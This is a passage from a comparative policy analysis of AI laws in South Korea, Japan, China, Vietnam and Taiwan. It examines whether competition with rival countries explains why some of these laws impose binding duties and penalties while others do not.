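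| Legal tradition | Willingness to pass new statutes with penalties | Voluntary guidelines on top of existing laws |
| Domestic industry | Building its own frontier models | Low private investment and slow adoption |
| Sexual deepfakes | A scandal in 2024, then criminal penalties in separate laws | A non-binding resolution asking for stronger measures |
| EU model | Similar tiers and labelling, without bans or large fines | Few of its features |

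South Korea and Japan have nearly the same stated goals. Korea's official AI plan, the 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to join the top three and mentions the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 as background. Japan's Basic AI Plan starts from the country's low ranking. Both governments were looking at their international ranking, so that can't explain why only one of them wrote duties into law.

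Their positions in the race may explain more. A country that hopes to come third can imagine other countries adopting its rules. A country in 12th place has a more urgent need to attract investment, and a light law is one of the few things a parliament can offer quickly. In the calculation, Japan's government would have assigned a higher value to L, the loss it feared, or a lower value to the benefit of acting first. This explanation fits both countries, but two countries are far too few to test it.

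Scandals don't seem to explain the AI Basic Act well, even though the Assembly passed it soon after one. In 2024, Korean users of the messaging app Telegram were found to have made sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls. The Assembly passed the Act at the end of that year but dealt with the scandal mainly in other laws. One made it a crime to view sexual deepfakes, and making them for distribution can bring five years in prison. The AI Basic Act adds only a labeling requirement. Lee points out that if someone used xAI's Grok to turn an ordinary photo into a sexual one, the Act would require a watermark on the result and would fine the company at most 30 million won for leaving it off.

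Japan's parliament was also worried about deepfakes, but both houses responded with a resolution urging the government to act. This suggests that Korean legislators are more inclined to respond to a harm with a statute. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the national AI committee, counted 477 AI-related bills in the current Assembly, a monthly rate more than four times the previous Assembly's, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*. The committee has now adopted a framework to make other ministries' laws consistent with the Basic Act.

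The Korean law's structure shows Europe's influence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* finds tiers and transparency duties like those in the AI Act, but no banned uses and much lower fines. A commentary from the Taiwanese university NYCU also sees similarities to C-27, a Canadian bill that never became law. This is diffusion but not a California effect, because Korea's internet companies wanted their government to wait rather than match Europe. According to 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home after the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, since Korea was already applying its own law. They did expect that companies selling abroad would need to prepare.

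The two countries don't seem to have raced against each other either. If they had, Korea would probably have cut its duties after Japan passed a lighter law in May 2025. Korea did propose suspending fines that September, but Lee's explanation doesn't mention Japan. A start-up would also gain little by moving from Seoul to Tokyo, because the Korean Act covers AI from abroad that affects users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum says companies may favour countries with lighter rules, but that data, computing power, talent and the general ease of doing business will matter as well.

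### An argument available from any position

American politicians say that their country must avoid strict rules because it is ahead and could lose its lead. Bae said that Korea couldn't slow down because it is behind. Japan's officials pointed to their country's 12th-place ranking. A government can make the race argument from any position in the ranking, and Lim showed that the argument can also support starting a regulation on time. An observer who hears it in a parliament therefore learns very little about whether the law will have binding duties.

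The race argument may explain the laws' penalties better than their duties. Only Korea chose to impose duties, but both governments avoided punishing AI companies under their new laws, citing innovation. Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the Korean law is much milder than observers expected. Both countries also budgeted far more for AI development than for safety or governance. Korea's science ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and under 30 billion won on safety and trust, or 224 to 1, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Japan's draft AI budget for 2026 set aside 455.9 billion yen for developing the technology and 1.1 billion for governance, or about 414 to 1. The categories don't match exactly, and safety research is cheaper than data centres, but the budgets alone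 give little indication of which country has the stricter law.

Without the race argument, Korea might have passed a law with larger fines, or it might have passed no law, since competitiveness was one of the reasons for having one. Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the ICT ministry, gave a more modest reason, saying it passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

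## Binding AI rules in China, Vietnam and Taiwan

Chinese companies have to file details of many public AI services with the government, label what the services produce and keep forbidden content out of them. American opponents of state AI laws often talk as if these companies faced few rules when they warn that strict regulation would put China ahead. China has no single AI law, and its leaders have repeatedly put one off. Vietnam and Taiwan both passed general AI laws in December 2025, but only Vietnam's puts duties on companies.

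### What Chinese companies have to do

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads in writing and enforcing most of China's binding AI rules. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* dates their foundations to 2022 and 2023, when the CAC and other departments issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and similar synthetic media, and generative AI. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms, and generative services of this kind also need a security assessment. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* adds that companies must keep officials updated as the technology changes.

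The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the algorithm registry as a reusable tool that would make each later regulation easier to build. The April 2026 ethics guideline supports this, because it ties a company's ethics evaluation to its algorithm filing.

| Rule | Date | Main duties | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | 2022 to 2023 | Filing with the CAC and control of content | Content |
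| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-made content | Content and deception |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | Ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment, alongside state support for research | Safety in general terms |
| Trial guideline on ethics review | April 2026 | Internal ethics committees and expert review of high-risk work | People's rights and safety |
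| Rules on human-like AI | 2026 | Security assessments for large companion services | Users' safety and content |

Most of the early rules concern content, including political speech, fraud and pornography. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argued that they had "little protective value" for the public and mainly helped the industry by signalling the state's support. The Decoder reported that Zhang considered Chinese rules laxer than European and American ones on everything except speech and content.

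That judgment is now somewhat out of date. The 2026 ethics guideline requires expert review of systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas, which resembles a law on high-risk AI. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that AI companions must pass a CAC security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, and that app stores must check that services comply before listing them.

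None of the binding rules in the table is a frontier law, and China addresses catastrophic risks mostly through guidance. A 2024 safety framework covered loss of control over AI, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that version 3.0, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models. Binding rules may follow. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), which summarizes press reports from November, says the country's economic planning agency has promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but gives no text or start date.

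The enforcement cases follow the same pattern, and none concerned a model with dangerous abilities. Mills reports that in 2026 the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI over labels. Local regulators have acted against services that skipped the filing, and prosecutors have charged the founder of a companion service, Alien Chat, over pornographic content that its AI produced. The market regulator protected a leading developer by pursuing people who ran counterfeit DeepSeek websites.

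Chinese courts seem fairly lenient towards software developers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court held that a provider of generative software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when their system is more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots and other physical AI.

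The American version of the race argument depends more on how much a rule burdens developers than on the rule's purpose. Filtering political speech and filing before launch take developers time and money whether or not they make anyone safer. The gap in benchmark scores that Abiri cites narrowed in 2024 and early 2025, when China's generative AI rules were already in force. Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the rules, but they evidently made rapid progress under them.

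### The national law that China put off

Observers once expected a comprehensive Chinese AI law in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*. In March 2025 Zhao Leji, who chairs the standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, promised only more research on AI and related fields. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reports that the law did not move up the cabinet's priority list in May.

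MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) sets this caution against "industry calls for growth and technology rivalry with the US". The link to the United States comes from MLex's reporters, not from a quoted official. A few weeks later, Zhou Guangquan, a vice chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, gave the clearest official explanation. Zhou saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

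This statement may well reflect a fear of losing to the United States, but it also fits an older Chinese habit of regulating one problem at a time. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* writes that the state often delays sweeping rules until problems become highly visible, as it did in the early years of the internet economy. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026) likewise describes regulators stepping in when an application began to cause social concern.

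Chinese scholars say that the government wants to protect innovation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The New York Times that China was wary of strict rules, "especially hard law". In July 2026 the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defended starting with rules for particular sectors and moving to a national law once conditions allowed. In the interview, published as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they also asked lawmakers to remove barriers to AI development. The interview does not mention the United States.

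Competition also gave some Chinese legislators a reason to want a comprehensive AI law. BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* describes a proposal from deputies who thought a unified law would help China become a global AI power. Lim made a similar argument for bringing South Korea's law into force on time.

The shelving may be temporary. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the cabinet put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda. Work on sector rules also continues, and Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) notes that draft revisions to the Road Traffic Safety Law include a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In the session that ended on November 6, the legislature ratified an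 agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization but passed no AI law.

### Vietnam loosened its draft and kept most of the duties

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 10, 2025, with 429 of the 434 voting deputies in favour, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry before launching a high-risk or medium-risk system. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and data, keep technical documents, allow for human intervention and show that the system conforms to the law. Companies must also label deepfakes and report serious incidents.

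The government's drafts were stricter than the final law in several places. The table compares them, using the October draft for foreign providers and the November draft for the rest.

| Subject | Drafts of autumn 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign providers | All need a legal representative in Vietnam | A contact point for high-risk systems, and a representative or local office only where certification is compulsory |
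| Risk levels | Four, with a ban on the highest | Three, with a separate list of banned acts |
| Fines | Up to 2 percent of the previous year's revenue | No amounts, which the government will set |
| Harm from high-risk systems | Providers and deployers pay even without fault | Deployers pay even if they followed the rules, and can recover the money from others if a contract allows |

If the race argument changed Vietnam's draft AI law, it most likely did so in the rules for foreign companies. In October, *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reported experts' warnings that the draft's sweeping provisions and penalties could discourage foreign investment. A later draft dropped requirements to store data in Vietnam and to register foreign providers, and cut the duties on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft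 AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. This sequence is consistent with the race argument having an effect, but the ministry could also have dropped the registration requirement because registering every foreign provider would have been a lot of work.

The other changes are less clearly cuts. The banned acts in the final law largely match the draft's top tier, which included deceiving people with fake content and exploiting children or other vulnerable groups. The missing fines may only reflect how Vietnam writes laws. According to MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government.

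Vietnamese officials openly acknowledged drawing on foreign laws. According to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the EU and South Korea, while the support for industry (including a development fund and vouchers for start-ups) was similar to Japan's. The law firm Rajah & Tann says in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that drafters took many of the law's concepts from the EU AI Act. Lawyers writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, call the law a clear case of the Brussels effect.

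Vietnam's AI law is a case of diffusion from a stricter jurisdiction, but no account of the drafting reports that Vietnamese exporters asked for EU-style rules, though Vogel's theory would predict that they did. MediaLaws suggests instead that the government wanted to look like a reliable trading partner for the EU, with which it has a free trade agreement. It also argues that competition with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for high-tech investment is a reason to have a formal law, because a law gives investors predictable rules. *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (Bảo Bình, 2025) reports that Ho Duc Thang, who directs the science ministry's digital technology institute, made a similar case in November. He said the point was "not to tighten management" but to create a safe, transparent legal framework that promotes innovation.

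Vietnam's implementing decree relaxed the deadlines for reporting incidents. It classifies AI systems, not the models inside them, so Vietnam has no rules for frontier models. A list of high-risk systems took effect in August 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. The list includes credit scoring that approves loans without a loan officer, automated exams, and software that rejects applications in ethnic and religious affairs without official review. It has no sector for hiring, which both the EU and Korea treat as sensitive.

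Vietnam is stricter than the EU about AI systems already in use, most of which are exempt from the EU's high-risk duties. In Vietnam, they must comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The EU's start date is now December 2027, so some of the duties Vietnam copied from the EU will apply in Vietnam first.

### Taiwan's law binds the government

Taiwan passed its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on December 23, 2025, and it took effect on January 14, 2026. The Act has 20 clauses and sets out seven principles, including transparency, human autonomy and accountability. It imposes no obligations on the private sector (Li and Hsiung, *AI Watch*) and has no penalties. It requires the government to fund AI, support companies and set up a strategy committee, which the cabinet announced in May 2026.

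The Act also favours developers where the law is unclear. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, point to a clause that gives priority to new technologies when AI rules conflict with existing laws. Another clause exempts developers from compensating people for harm from high-risk applications during research and development. Mok and Chu, who welcome the Act, call this a clear message that Taiwan puts innovation first, and place the law closer to the American and Japanese approaches than to those of the EU and South Korea.

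*Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, names no foreign law as a model. It lists stronger international competitiveness among the Act's aims, alongside social ethics and cultural values, and says the government wants to build on Taiwan's lead in semiconductors by combining hardware with software. Foreign influence may instead come through risk classification. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Act requires the ministry to write a framework for this in line with international ones. The ministry has since issued version 1.0, and other ministries could later use the framework to write binding rules for their sectors.

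The race argument may have kept duties out of Taiwan's Act from the start, but the ministry's account of the drafting, which began in 2024, gives no sign that lawmakers weakened a stricter version. Like Japan's Act, Taiwan's promotes AI and imposes few duties. Vietnam's law mixes promotion and duties.

### Did any of them follow a rival?

Among the Chinese texts, the generative AI rules changed most visibly. The draft of April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Under the version adopted that July, they must take effective measures to improve the data. MLex treats such changes as evidence of a pro-growth strategy. They came months after the release of ChatGPT, so fear of falling behind American companies is a plausible motive. But the United States had no federal law on generative AI, so China was not matching or undercutting a rival's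 rule. Even without foreign competition, Chinese companies would have objected to a guarantee they could not meet.

In 2026 China added AI rules while the Trump administration was trying to remove those of American states, whereas a race to the bottom would have led China to loosen its own. American models may have had more influence on Beijing than American laws did. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the authorities saw Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to national security. In July, three months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, the state was already building a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). But the benchmark's stated targets include data leaks and false answers, and China's first safety framework predates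 Mythos by two years.

Vietnam had the clearest opportunity to follow another jurisdiction in easing its rules. Three weeks before Vietnam's National Assembly voted, the European Commission proposed postponing its own high-risk rules. The Assembly still set a start date less than three months away. The reported warnings about Vietnam's draft were about foreign investors, and none referred to a neighbour that had loosened its rules.

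Official statements are weak evidence about motives in all three places. In October 2024, an official from the legal commission of China's legislature spent much of a speech comparing Chinese, American and European AI legislation. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, such officials need the commission's approval to speak in public, so the speech gives the institution's view. It shows that the drafters monitor their rivals' laws, but not that they would write a different law without them.

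A spokesman introducing the AI provisions of the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 said they aimed to balance development and security (Cao 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). Vietnamese and Taiwanese officials described their aims in much the same way, though the laws differ greatly in strictness. Chinese officials may also prefer not to admit that they loosened a rule for fear of the United States, so their silence is only weak evidence that they did not.

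Successive drafts are more useful, but none of these countries has a public record of lobbying, like the letters about California's SB 1047, that would show who asked for each cut. In Vietnam, anyone will at least be able to compare the fine the government chooses with the November draft's ceiling of 2 percent of revenue.
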